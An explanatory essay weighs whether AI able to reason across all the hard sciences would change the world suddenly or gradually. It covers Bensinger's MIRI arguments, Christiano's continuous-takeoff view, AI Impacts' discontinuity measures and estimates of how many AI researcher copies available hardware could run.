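# Whether AI that is good at science in general would have a large, fast and sudden impact

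## What is being claimed, and by whom

STEM-level AI is hypothetical AI that could reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as people can. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) Some forecasters expect it to far exceed human scientists soon after its invention and change the world abruptly. Others expect the change to be just as large but to build up continuously, or to take decades.

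The abrupt view got its present form in early 2023 from Rob Bensinger, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He first wrote in an online forum comment that he expected "general STEM AI" to far exceed human scientific ability. In April he expanded the comment into an essay, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), which MIRI published. The claim about science is the first of the essay's ten reasons for fearing that AI will destroy humanity, and a reader can accept or reject it without taking a position on the other nine.

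### What "STEM-level" means

AI with human-like breadth is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but people define the term differently. Bensinger conceded that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, might already count under some definitions. He wanted a clearer threshold, so he used the term "STEM-level AGI", or STEM-level AI for short. His follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), defines it as AI with "the basic mental machinery" for human-level reasoning about all the hard sciences.

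A STEM-level system might have the machinery to solve physics problems but lack the knowledge, like many clever people who have never studied the field. A narrow system, by contrast, is competent at only one kind of problem. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, considers only sequences of Go positions. Bensinger treats generality as a matter of degree, since AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero was already somewhat less narrow.

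He also gave two examples of abilities that he expects people to automate only once they have STEM-level AI, if ever. One is matching smart humans across all the scientific work they do in a particular hard science. The other is performing open-heart surgery with a high success rate in an ordinary operating theatre, which is messy and unstandardised. He allowed that engineers could in principle build a narrow system for either job, but he strongly expects them to find a general reasoner first.

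These examples are practical markers, not part of the definition. If Bensinger is right, an AI system that passed either one would be strong evidence that STEM-level AI had arrived. Failing would be much weaker evidence that it had not, because a system could have the mental machinery but lack a surgeon's hands or training in chemistry. The scientific marker is demanding because it covers "all" of the scientific work in a field. Chemists choose problems, design and run experiments, get equipment to work and decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or the product of a contaminated sample, so a program that excels at only one of these tasks does not yet match a chemist.

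Bensinger makes two main arguments. The first is that automating all the sciences at once would be worth far more than the sum of automating each one separately, because insights in one field lead to insights in others. The second is that software, unlike a human workforce, can grow with the hardware available, so whoever owns a program that does good research can get more research by adding computers. He supports both with further reasons, mostly about the limits of human brains.

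The hardware argument depends on how developers train and run AI. A modern AI system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers. During training, computers adjust those numbers repeatedly until the network's outputs come close to what its developers want. Running the system means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. Compute is the computing power used to train AI systems, run them or do experiments on them. Training takes far more compute than running a single copy, and a company can load the finished system onto as many machines as it can afford. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents (running AI systems that each carry out a task of many steps) in parallel for some 88 hours on one problem about fluids, according to Xinhua's *AI科研成果井喷，人类科学家何为* (2026).

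### Large, fast and discontinuous

Bensinger wrote that STEM-level AI would probably vastly outperform human intelligence "immediately (or very quickly)". The parenthesis matters because people who discuss this view often conflate three claims. An impact is large if the world changes a lot. It is fast if the change happens within a short time, such as a few years. It is discontinuous if a single advance puts some measure of progress far above its earlier trend. None of these claims is about how soon anyone will build STEM-level AI.

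Each claim can hold without the others. Electricity had a large impact, but it took decades. If a measure has grown by 0.1% a year and then grows by 2% in one year, it has jumped about nineteen years ahead of its trend, but hardly anyone would notice. To see the difference between fast and discontinuous, suppose an index of scientific output starts at 100 and follows one of two paths.

| Year | Accelerating path | Growth in the year | Jumping path | Growth in the year |
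|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 110 | 10% |
| 2 | 132 | 20% | 121 | 10% |
| 3 | 185 | 40% | 133 | 10% |
| 4 | 333 | 80% | 146 | 10% |
| 5 | 865 | 160% | 865 | 491% |

Output grows almost ninefold in five years on both paths, so the change is equally large and takes equally long. On the accelerating path, the growth rate doubles every year. An observer who spotted the doubling by year 3 could predict the rest, and by year 4 output has more than tripled, which gives everybody some warning. On the jumping path, nobody could predict the fifth year's growth from the first four years.

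AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, measures such jumps in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by converting an advance into years of progress at the old rate and subtracting the years it actually took. In the group's example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years, and large if it is 100 years or more. On the jumping path in the table, the step from 146 to 865 would have taken about 19 years at 10% growth but took one, so it is a moderate discontinuity of about 18 years.

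Whether a change looks sudden depends on the trend it is compared with. AI Impacts compared the *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, with the record of large British warships. The ship was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, in which size grows by a constant percentage. Depending on how size is measured, it was 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. People who expect steady growth will therefore see breaks where people who expect acceleration see very little, and some of the disagreement about AI is about which trend to use as the baseline.

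Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the best-known defender of continuous change, uses the accelerating baseline. Martin (2020), in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, quotes him as describing AI as "another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing". Martin points out that the industrial revolution looks like an explosion on a graph of world output over the past 10,000 years, but that a single hyperbolic curve fits the whole record. Christiano expects AI to bring a faster trend of this kind. A break in the trend would require a new mode of growth, which would appear as either a sudden step in what AI can do or a sudden change in how fast it improves. The AI Impacts method detects steps better than changes in speed, because it may take several measurements to distinguish a steeper slope from the old trend.

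Writers on the subject use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed a test for what he then called a slow takeoff: world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The label has caused confusion, because an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, which is slow only compared with what might follow. "Continuous takeoff" is the better name, because it describes a takeoff that has no sudden jumps but can still be fast. Christiano put the chance of a sudden takeoff at about one in three, as Alexander (2022) reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

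### Who expects what

MIRI's researchers hold the abrupt view most firmly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) restates it for a general audience, saying that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at everything, and is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long. The case for a sudden jump, rather than just fast progress, goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who suggested in 2008 that general intelligence might have a critical threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction. An AI system below the threshold would improve its own design a little and then stall, while one slightly above it would keep improving. Martin observes that this reasoning depends on the threshold. AI that improves AI is enough to make progress fast, but if weaker systems can already speed up research a little,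 the acceleration begins early and there need not be a sudden jump.

Christiano expects continuity because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full version, so somebody builds it first. A slightly worse version of very powerful AI would itself transform the world, so on this view the upheaval starts before AI reaches human level, and sooner than on MIRI's view. Tom Davidson modelled the takeoff in terms of compute and forecast that it would be continuous but very fast. He predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a further year, according to Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect something like a century of technological progress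 in a decade once AI can substitute for human researchers, and their argument does not require a sudden jump.

These two camps are closer than their quarrels suggest. Bensinger noted in 2023 that Christiano, too, allowed little time between human-level science and superintelligence. As Bensinger understood him, Christiano was betting on decades between GPT-4 and human-level science. Christiano now sounds more urgent. In November 2026 he warned on a podcast that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*).

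Both camps disagree more deeply with those who expect AI to spread slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this slower view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They accept that the impact may be large but deny that it will be fast. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, summarises the process in four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt them, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit. Each step depends on the ones before it, and a better model does little to speed a hospital or a ministry through the later ones. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan said AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades".

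Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he argues, no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work. On this view, AI's capabilities might jump without causing an equally sudden change in the world. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They contrast this view with that of the many AI company chief executives who predict a century of progress within the next few years.

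### AI in science as of December 2026

AI systems now produce first-rate mathematics. VentureBeat reported in *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, and that days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a 1979 conjecture about computational difficulty. Human researchers still decide what to work on, supply the initial strategies and work out what the results mean.

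Laboratory science has seen no comparable acceleration. Xinhua reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 66.7% on BioBasicsBench, which tests whether AI can read real laboratory data such as microscope images and instrument output. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues in *AI in Science* (2026) said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Experiments are the main obstacle to AI reaching Bensinger's marker, which is to match humans across the whole of one science. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, says that the experiments machines can run are still "mostly some chemistry experiments" and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

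## The conceptual argument that general scientific ability is different in kind

Bensinger's case starts from what human brains can do, what scientific reasoning requires and how far people fall short of what is possible. It does not start from measurements of AI systems. He did not number his reasons, but they fall into five steps:

1. Human brains can do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), although neither played any part in their evolution. One ability therefore opens up many sciences.
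2. Reasoning about the physical world requires things that a Go program lacks: models at several levels of detail, and a strict choice of what to think about.
3. All the sciences together yield more than the sum of what each would yield alone.
4. Human scientists are nowhere near the limit of scientific ability.
5. Any one of several advantages would take STEM-level AI past human scientists, whereas staying near human level would require many things to hold at once.

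Steps 1 to 3 are reasons to expect a large impact, and steps 4 and 5 are reasons to expect a fast one. None of these steps implies a discontinuity. Defenders of the abrupt view need further arguments for that, about thresholds and about types of AI that nobody has invented yet.

### One ability, many sciences

Bensinger argues in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that people use one problem-solving ability to avoid poisonous berries, form powerful alliances, invent the steam engine and reach the Moon. Natural selection favoured people who could do the first two, but it never favoured people for being good at astronomy, and yet their descendants could do science. He argues that this matters even if nobody can define general intelligence precisely. Because the ability arose early and without any pressure towards science, he expects general reasoners to come before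 narrow systems that can do the whole of one science.

Some people go further and draw an analogy between human evolution and AI. Humans are close to other hominids (the great apes and their extinct relatives) in evolutionary time but far ahead of them in achievement. A small improvement in brains may therefore have brought an enormous improvement in results, and a small improvement in AI may do the same. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of such arguments from about 2018, rates this one as weak. Natural selection favoured short-term physical and social success, and it is unclear that humans were unusually far ahead of their predecessors by that measure. If it had favoured science instead, there would probably have been animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that did science somewhat worse than people do. AI developers are aiming at scientific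 ability, so they should produce the intermediate stages that human evolution lacked.

Individual brains may also explain less of human success than proponents of the argument assume. Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), describes the human brain as a standard primate brain that is somewhat larger and has longer to learn. On his account, the major change was language, which let people pass on their knowledge. He argues that this change happens only once, and that AI will not repeat it because developers already train AI on what humans have written down.

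Culture alone cannot explain the gap between humans and other apes. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none learned algebra, so some difference between the brains must let people absorb a culture and add to it. But Cannell's point still weakens the analogy, because today's AI systems already draw on the accumulated knowledge that helped humans surpass other apes.

Researchers also disagree about whether generality arrives all at once. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that a mind either can adapt to any field or cannot. But he expects the underlying qualities, such as how general a system's learned rules of thumb are, to grow smoothly, so he expects no jump when a system gains this ability. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, expects AI to take over steadily more complex parts of AI research. She thinks this could happen quickly, but she does not expect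 a long period of little change that ends when one missing piece is found.

Language models have developed much as Shah and Cotra expected. Early models wrote fluent essays but failed at school arithmetic, later ones solved competition problems, and Claude has now helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### What AlphaGo and a scientist must represent

AlphaGo can represent any Go position completely because each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white, but nobody can do the same for a bridge, a cell or a storm. In his essay for MIRI, Bensinger says that a general reasoner has to model the world at many levels of detail and pick the level that suits the question. An engineer who wants to know why a bridge has cracked might think about the traffic, then one girder, then the grain of the steel in a single weld.

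The same engineer also has to ignore nearly everything else, which is Bensinger's other requirement. There are endless questions to ask about the physical world, so a reasoner must use most of its computing power on the few that bear on the problem. AlphaGo also has to ignore most possible moves, but it can do so with rules of thumb that work only for Go, while scientists need rules of thumb that work on problems nobody has met before.

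Cannell thinks the difference is mostly one of size. A very small neural network can learn everything there is to predict about Go, so a bigger one gains nothing. The real world is so much more complicated that networks keep improving as they get bigger, if developers supply enough data and compute. On this view, a scientist needs only more of what AlphaGo has. One reader replied that AI also plays the computer game Dota 2 at a superhuman level, though it is far more complicated than Go, so the complexity of the world cannot be all that matters.

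Language models are evidence for Cannell here. Developers trained them to predict text and then to solve problems, without designing a separate ability to change the level of detail or choose what to think about. In 2023 Bensinger did not believe that GPT-4 had all the basic mental machinery for science, and he was unsure whether systems of its type would ever match smart humans at it. Proving the Riemann hypothesis certainly requires choosing strictly what to think about, even with a human partner.

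We can learn less from a proof about whether language models can model physical things, because a proof doesn't involve any. The evidence that they have this ability is weaker, since GPT-6 Astra still makes many mistakes when it reads real laboratory data. If Bensinger's two requirements are right, language models have come closer to meeting the requirement about choosing thoughts than the one about modelling the world.

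### What combining the sciences adds

Bensinger supports his claim about combining the sciences only in a footnote, where he writes that researchers can found new fields and that one insight can lead to dozens more that depend on it. The discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 is the kind of example that would support his claim. It combined X-ray images from physics, the chemistry of DNA's components and a biological question about how cells copy their genes, and much of modern biology grew out of it.

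The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of fields. Ten fields make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Most pairs may yield nothing, though, and Bensinger doesn't estimate how valuable the others are.

A bigger difficulty is that humanity already has all the sciences. Different people specialize in different ones, but physicists and biologists read each other's papers and set up joint laboratories. AI would add only the ability to combine the sciences within one system instead of across a community of specialists. That may still make a large difference. Bensinger suggests that some insights might occur only to a reasoner that can see the connections between hundreds or thousands of formal structures at once, which a committee cannot do.

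AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, shows how much the community can contribute. It is about as narrow as AlphaGo, and it does not choose questions or run experiments. Yet biologists all over the world use it, and two of its developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Specialists in medicine, chemistry and genetics supplied knowledge from their own fields and found uses for the predicted shapes. A narrow system can therefore set off the chain of further insights that Bensinger describes, as long as people carry it on.

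AlphaFold also shows that developers can sometimes turn a question about the physical world into something like a board game. The input and output have a fixed form, the score is clear, and decades of laboratory work had produced a large collection of solved examples. Cannell expects many more such specialist systems. Nobody knows how many scientific questions will fit this pattern, but people won't need a general reasoner to automate the ones that do.

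None of this refutes Bensinger's prediction about matching humans across a whole science, because AlphaFold does only one part of a structural biologist's job. It even supports his case on one point, since much of the experimental data had been public for years before anyone found a method that got so much out of it. Better reasoning might get more out of other data that scientists already have.

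Today's language models are a more direct test of the value of combining sciences, because a single model has learned from the literature of all of them. If the separation of specialists were the main limit on science, we should now be seeing many useful results that cross fields. There are plenty of new ideas, but the growing backlog of untested hypotheses in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues suggests that laboratory science is no longer limited by a lack of new connections. Mathematicians may gain more from the same breadth, because they can check an idea by proving it.

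### How far humans are from the ceiling

People can barely multiply modest numbers in their heads, they hold only a few things in working memory, and their reasoning is full of biases and blind spots. Bensinger adds that scientists and mathematicians have often taken decades to make technically simple advances. He finds this unsurprising, because science is far too recent for evolution to have adapted brains to it, apart from basic skills such as telling four objects from five. Engineers, by contrast, can deliberately improve an AI system's mathematical ability, using tools that have no counterpart in evolution. He also cites how quickly game-playing programs passed the best humans.

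In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, reaches the same conclusion from the design of the brain. He says that an AI with a similar design could have more neurons, run faster and have better motivation, with more curiosity about ideas and less interest in status and gossip.

Cannell doubts that biases hold people back much. They did not stop programmers such as John Carmack, known for his video games, from quickly getting nearly everything possible out of each new generation of hardware. AI systems that learn from human writing also pick up human biases along with the knowledge. In a discussion below his essay, Cannell argued that ability seems to level off at the top. About 100 billion people have lived, and he sees no sign that any of them was ten times as able as Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. This is evidence of a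 limit on human brains, which have to fit inside a skull and run on food, but not of a limit on machines.

People on the other side of the argument cite the same historical figures. In 1905, while working full-time in the Swiss patent office, Einstein explained Brownian motion (the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid), proposed that light comes in packets and introduced special relativity. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, an online essay, points out that Einstein's brain differed little from other physicists' and that he did not need three times as much training. The essay infers that near the top of the human range, small gains in intelligence bring very large gains in science.

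Readers of the essay offered a simpler explanation. Whoever is slightly ahead of everyone else makes the available discoveries first, so a small lead in ability can produce a huge lead in credit. Another reader suggested that most human brains are poorly tuned for abstract physics, because it had no use in prehistory, and that Einstein's happened to be well tuned. Developers already tune AI systems for abstract reasoning, so if this reader is right, small adjustments would help AI less than they helped Einstein.

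Still, the claim that humans are far from the ceiling is the best supported of the five. Mathematicians, for example, have not proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. But AI could approach a high ceiling quickly or slowly. AI Impacts notes that humans reached human-level intelligence without soon becoming far more intelligent, although people usually explain this by the physical limits of brains.

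### Uneven ability

So far the argument has treated scientific ability as a quantity that can be higher or lower, with humans at some point on the scale. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that there is any such scale. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. There are very many goals and environments, and every way of weighting them is arbitrary. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, equally reasonable one a very different number.

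They argue that human intelligence is not general in any absolute sense either. People learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic, read slowly and soon forget facts, and nearly all human plans would fail in the deep sea. They also expect AI to be "strange intelligence", with superhuman and subhuman abilities side by side, sometimes within one subject. Neither an odd mistake nor a high score on an IQ test would then settle whether a system has great general ability.

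Bensinger can accept much of this, since he says that human brains are not perfectly general. His first step requires only a single ability that works across many sciences, not one that works for everything. But if abilities are uneven, it becomes harder to say when STEM-level AI has arrived. An AI system that proves famous conjectures but misreads instrument output is above human level at one task and below it at another. The benefits of scientific AI would then arrive in stages, with mathematics first and animal experiments much later, which looks more like continuous change than a jump.

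Uneven abilities can also produce a jump, as AI Impacts describes. To replace a human, a system must reach a minimum level at every skill the job requires. By the time its worst skill is good enough, its other skills may be far beyond human level. For example, a car that is safe enough to drive itself everywhere might be far better than people at detecting bicycles, so bicycle safety would improve suddenly when such cars became common.

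AI Impacts answers that machines rarely have to replace a human all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars will bring no leap in navigation. But people cannot borrow every advantage a machine has. If a computer thinks very fast but cannot drive safely, its speed does not help a human driver. The same may be true of science. A chemist can borrow a language model's knowledge today, but the chemist's own hands and judgement still set the pace of the experiment. If AI then acquired those skills, its speed would suddenly become useful.

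### Several ways past human level

The fifth step is a claim about probabilities. Bensinger calls the hypothesis that STEM-level AI quickly outperforms humans "disjunctive", meaning that any of several advantages could make it true. He lists speed, mathematical ability, scalability with hardware and skill at improving hardware. The opposite hypothesis is that AI reaches human scientific ability and stays there long enough for people to adapt. Bensinger calls it "conjunctive", because all those advantages would have to fall short.

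This reasoning is strongest if the advantages are independent of one another. Suppose that each of the four has an independent 30% chance of being enough. The chance that all four fail is then 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one is enough is 76%. But all four help with thinking, so they may all fail if science depends mainly on slow experiments. Suppose there is a 50% chance that thinking is what limits science, and that each advantage has an independent 60% chance of being enough if it is, and no chance if it isn't. Each advantage still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is enough falls to 49%.

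| Relation between the four advantages | Chance that at least one is enough |
|---|---|
| Independent | 76% |
| All depend on whether thinking limits science | 49% |
| All succeed or fail together | 30% |

The percentages are made up, but any shared obstacle has the same effect. Bensinger does not say how much the advantages depend on one another, so his list is a reason to think a fast overtaking is more likely, but it does not show how likely.

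Byrnes also describes a separate, Christiano-style objection about timing. Developers will use speed, scale and copying to make up for AI's weaknesses before it reaches human level. Those advantages will already have helped AI reach that level, so they cannot lift it any further. Language models fit this description well. They have long been faster than any scientist and trained on more text than any scientist could read, and for years that only partly made up for poor reasoning. Byrnes replies that something must be holding the system back in the meantime, and that takeoff will be smooth only if this obstacle takes a long time to remove. He cannot think of such an obstacle for the kind of AI he expects, but laboratory work is an obvious candidate for today's AI.

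Besides quickly overtaking human scientists or staying at their level, AI may pass them at a steady pace that gives people time to react. The disjunctive argument counts against AI staying at human level for long, but not against this steady progress.

### Nine tenths of the understanding

Nate Soares of MIRI gives an argument for a real discontinuity. In *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021), he imagines an AI system that designs nanomachines (machines the size of molecules). A system that gets 90% of the way through the reasoning probably builds machines that do nothing, rather than machines with 90% of the effect. He adds that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds.

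This is plainly right for a single project, such as a bridge, which is useless if it crosses only nine tenths of a river. But science consists of many projects that need different levels of understanding. If the requirements of 1,000 projects were spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100, an AI system that improved from 90 to 91 would make ten more projects possible, and total output would rise smoothly even though each project is all-or-nothing. Output jumps only if a large share of the projects need the same missing ability, such as noticing one's own mistakes over months of work. The comparison with six-year-olds shows that quantity cannot always replace quality, but it leaves out intermediate levels of ability, such as those of ten-year-olds, students and trainees.

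People may also pay more to reach a valuable threshold that they can see coming. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the higher price would offset the gun's greater usefulness, so value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts suggests nuclear weapons as a possible real case, because their explosive power per kilogram jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not clearly jump. The group calls this reasoning theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

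Crossing a threshold may also have little effect at first. In an online discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano remarked that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it was important. Flight is a clear threshold, since a machine either stays up or does not, but it took an industry to make aeroplanes important.

### Byrnes's undiscovered learning method

Byrnes expects a jump for a different reason. He thinks that language models are the wrong type of AI and that researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he describes as 100 million repeating units that all learn in more or less the same way, whether they deal with vision, language or new scientific theories. The design also has to be simple enough to fit into the small human genome. An AI system with the same learning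 method could work out robotics or industrial design for itself, as a person can, without special engineering for each new task.

Byrnes guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years, to get from the first impressive system of this type to one that far exceeds humans at nearly everything. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research.

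His estimate is so low because of how the system would learn. Language models acquire human knowledge easily by imitating text, so they became useful while still far below expert level. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go without studying human games. Most of the hard work would therefore come before anyone found the system useful, and after that a little more training would take it past human level, even without AI that improves AI.

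Intelligence may be simple, but so are many other inventions, and AI Impacts points out that large jumps in technology are still rare. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs seldom go undiscovered for years, though he cites a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Simple ideas can also take a long time to develop. A few dozen pages can explain the core of a language model, yet researchers took years to turn the idea into good systems. Researchers could also combine a new learning method with imitation of human text, which would make the method useful early, as happened with language models.

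Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats the history of AI as a family tree that runs from the neural networks of the 1950s, through the transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models), to the 2024 models that reason step by step. AI that matches humans will very likely still use neural networks, because the brain is one. The later a new type of AI branches off, the more of today's methods it can reuse, and the less likely it is to start out obscure.

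Byrnes and Cannell also disagree, by a factor of a thousand or more, about how much compute it would take to train a human-level system. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train one from scratch. Cannell estimates that a brain's learning over 32 years is equivalent to 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on today's chips, a range that includes his estimate of GPT-4's training compute. If Cannell is right, only an organisation with a large data centre could train such a system, and it could hardly appear without warning.

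Byrnes's low opinion of language models now looks mistaken. In 2025 he expected them to remain a "mundane productivity enhancer", like programming tools and search engines. He cited the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved despite a million-dollar prize, as an example of a valuable discovery that people can fail to make for a long time. The following year, a language model helped to prove it. The brain is evidence that a better learning method may still exist, but such a method would now have to surpass language models that already do research. Byrnes predicts that language models will never pass a harder test, which is to start a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

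## The argument that research done by software grows with hardware

Bensinger's second main argument is about the number of researchers rather than their ability. A newborn takes about 25 years to become a research scientist, and spending more money barely shortens that. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, which is a doubling about every ten and a half years.

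The research group Epoch AI observes in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* that companies have doubled the number of AI chips each year, which nobody can do with the human population. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, multiply three yearly trends. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the compute. Together these give about 11-fold growth in effective computing power each year, which they round down to tenfold. At that rate, an AI research workforce could grow as much in two years as the American one did in seventy, if investment kept growing as fast.

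### Four ways to use more hardware

The simplest use of extra chips is to run more copies of an AI system. Each copy has everything the original learned, including its memory of a half-finished project. A laboratory that hires a chemist has to wait while she learns about its equipment and unpublished failures, but the owner of an AI system can start a thousand copies that already have this information, and stop them when the work runs out. The drawback is that if one copy overlooks a certain kind of mistake, the others probably will too.

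Extra hardware can also make a single copy run faster, within limits. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a second computer cannot start on the next page while the first is still writing this one. Engineers can split the calculation for each token among several chips, but the chips then spend more time waiting for one another. Eventually adding chips stops helping, and more speed requires better chips or a more efficient model. The speed of a single copy is especially valuable for long chains of reasoning, because ten copies cannot finish a chain ten times as fast as one.

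Longer thinking means spending more computation on a single problem, for example by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by trying several approaches and comparing the results. *Adaptive parallel reasoning* (Xie and Lian, 2026) surveys methods that let a model decide when to split a problem into independent parts and how many to work on at once. Longer thinking helps most when the system can recognise a good answer, and least when the problem depends on a measurement that nobody has made.

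Making more copies of a trained system, running it faster or letting it think longer doesn't change the system itself. The owner can instead train a larger model, with more adjustable numbers, which is usually more capable. Capability may matter more than the number of copies, since Chan and colleagues point out that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. But a leading company's training run can take three months or more, and each copy of a larger model needs more compute, so the same chips can run fewer of them.

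Size is also unlikely to be a source of progress that developers overlook until the last moment, because they already use it to make up for AI's weaknesses. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, according to Genewein and colleagues.

### How many copies the training hardware could run

Because training takes so much more compute than running, a company that has just trained a system owns enough chips to run a great many copies of it. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, and that each performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about a third of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Suppose also that one copy needs 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. This would suit a model that uses 100 billion adjustable numbers for each token, performs two operations with each number and writes 100 tokens a second. The calculation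 is then:

(100,000 × 3 × 10¹⁴) ÷ (2 × 10¹³) = 1.5 million copies

If the training took 100 days, a single copy would have to run for about 410,000 years to perform as many operations.

The example assumes that the chips are as efficient at running the model as at training it. In practice they are often less efficient, because they spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. It also assumes that the company uses every chip for research. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

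| Change to the example | Copies |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,500,000 |
| Chips are a fifth as efficient at running the model | 300,000 |
| Each copy needs ten times as much compute | 150,000 |
| The company needs nine tenths of its chips for other work | 150,000 |
| All three of these changes | 3,000 |
| Better algorithms cut the compute per copy to a third | 4,500,000 |

A copy that writes 100 tokens a second without stopping produces 8.64 million tokens a day. Chan and colleagues count half a million tokens as one researcher's working day, because models wrote about that much in runs of up to eight hours on a test of AI research tasks. By that measure, each copy does the work of 17 researchers, and 1.5 million copies do the work of 26 million.

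Chan and colleagues' own estimate is similar. They start from the roughly 10¹³ tokens that OpenAI alone can generate in a day and arrive at about 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. In their main text, they give the more cautious figure of "at least millions of top human researchers". The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also assumes that a day's worth of tokens amounts to a day's worth of good research, which is disputed.

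Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated for Epoch AI that OpenAI's hardware could do the work of tens of millions of people, though only on the limited range of tasks that AI can already handle. Chan and colleagues used the same method, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, worked from prices instead and calculated that half an hour of one H100 is equivalent to an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. On that basis, 100,000 chips running all day do the work of 600,000 people working eight-hour days. That is about one-fortieth of the 26 million, but still far more than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ.

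Uncertainty about what AI can do matters more than uncertainty about the number of copies. The economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has one variable for how much work a unit of compute yields on tasks that AI can do, and another for the share of tasks that AI can do. Adding chips increases the amount of work but not the share of tasks. A million copies of an AI that can interpret tissue samples but not prepare them would still need somebody to do the preparation.

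Chips are also scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. AI companies need their chips to serve customers, run experiments and train the next model. A company will assign a chip to an AI chemist only if it expects the chemistry to be worth more than those other uses.

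Falling costs ease the shortage, though mostly for abilities that older models already had. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. But the most useful research may need the newest models, which Genewein and colleagues warn may require much more compute. They add that cheaper AI can raise demand, for example in computer security, where attackers and defenders would both use more of it.

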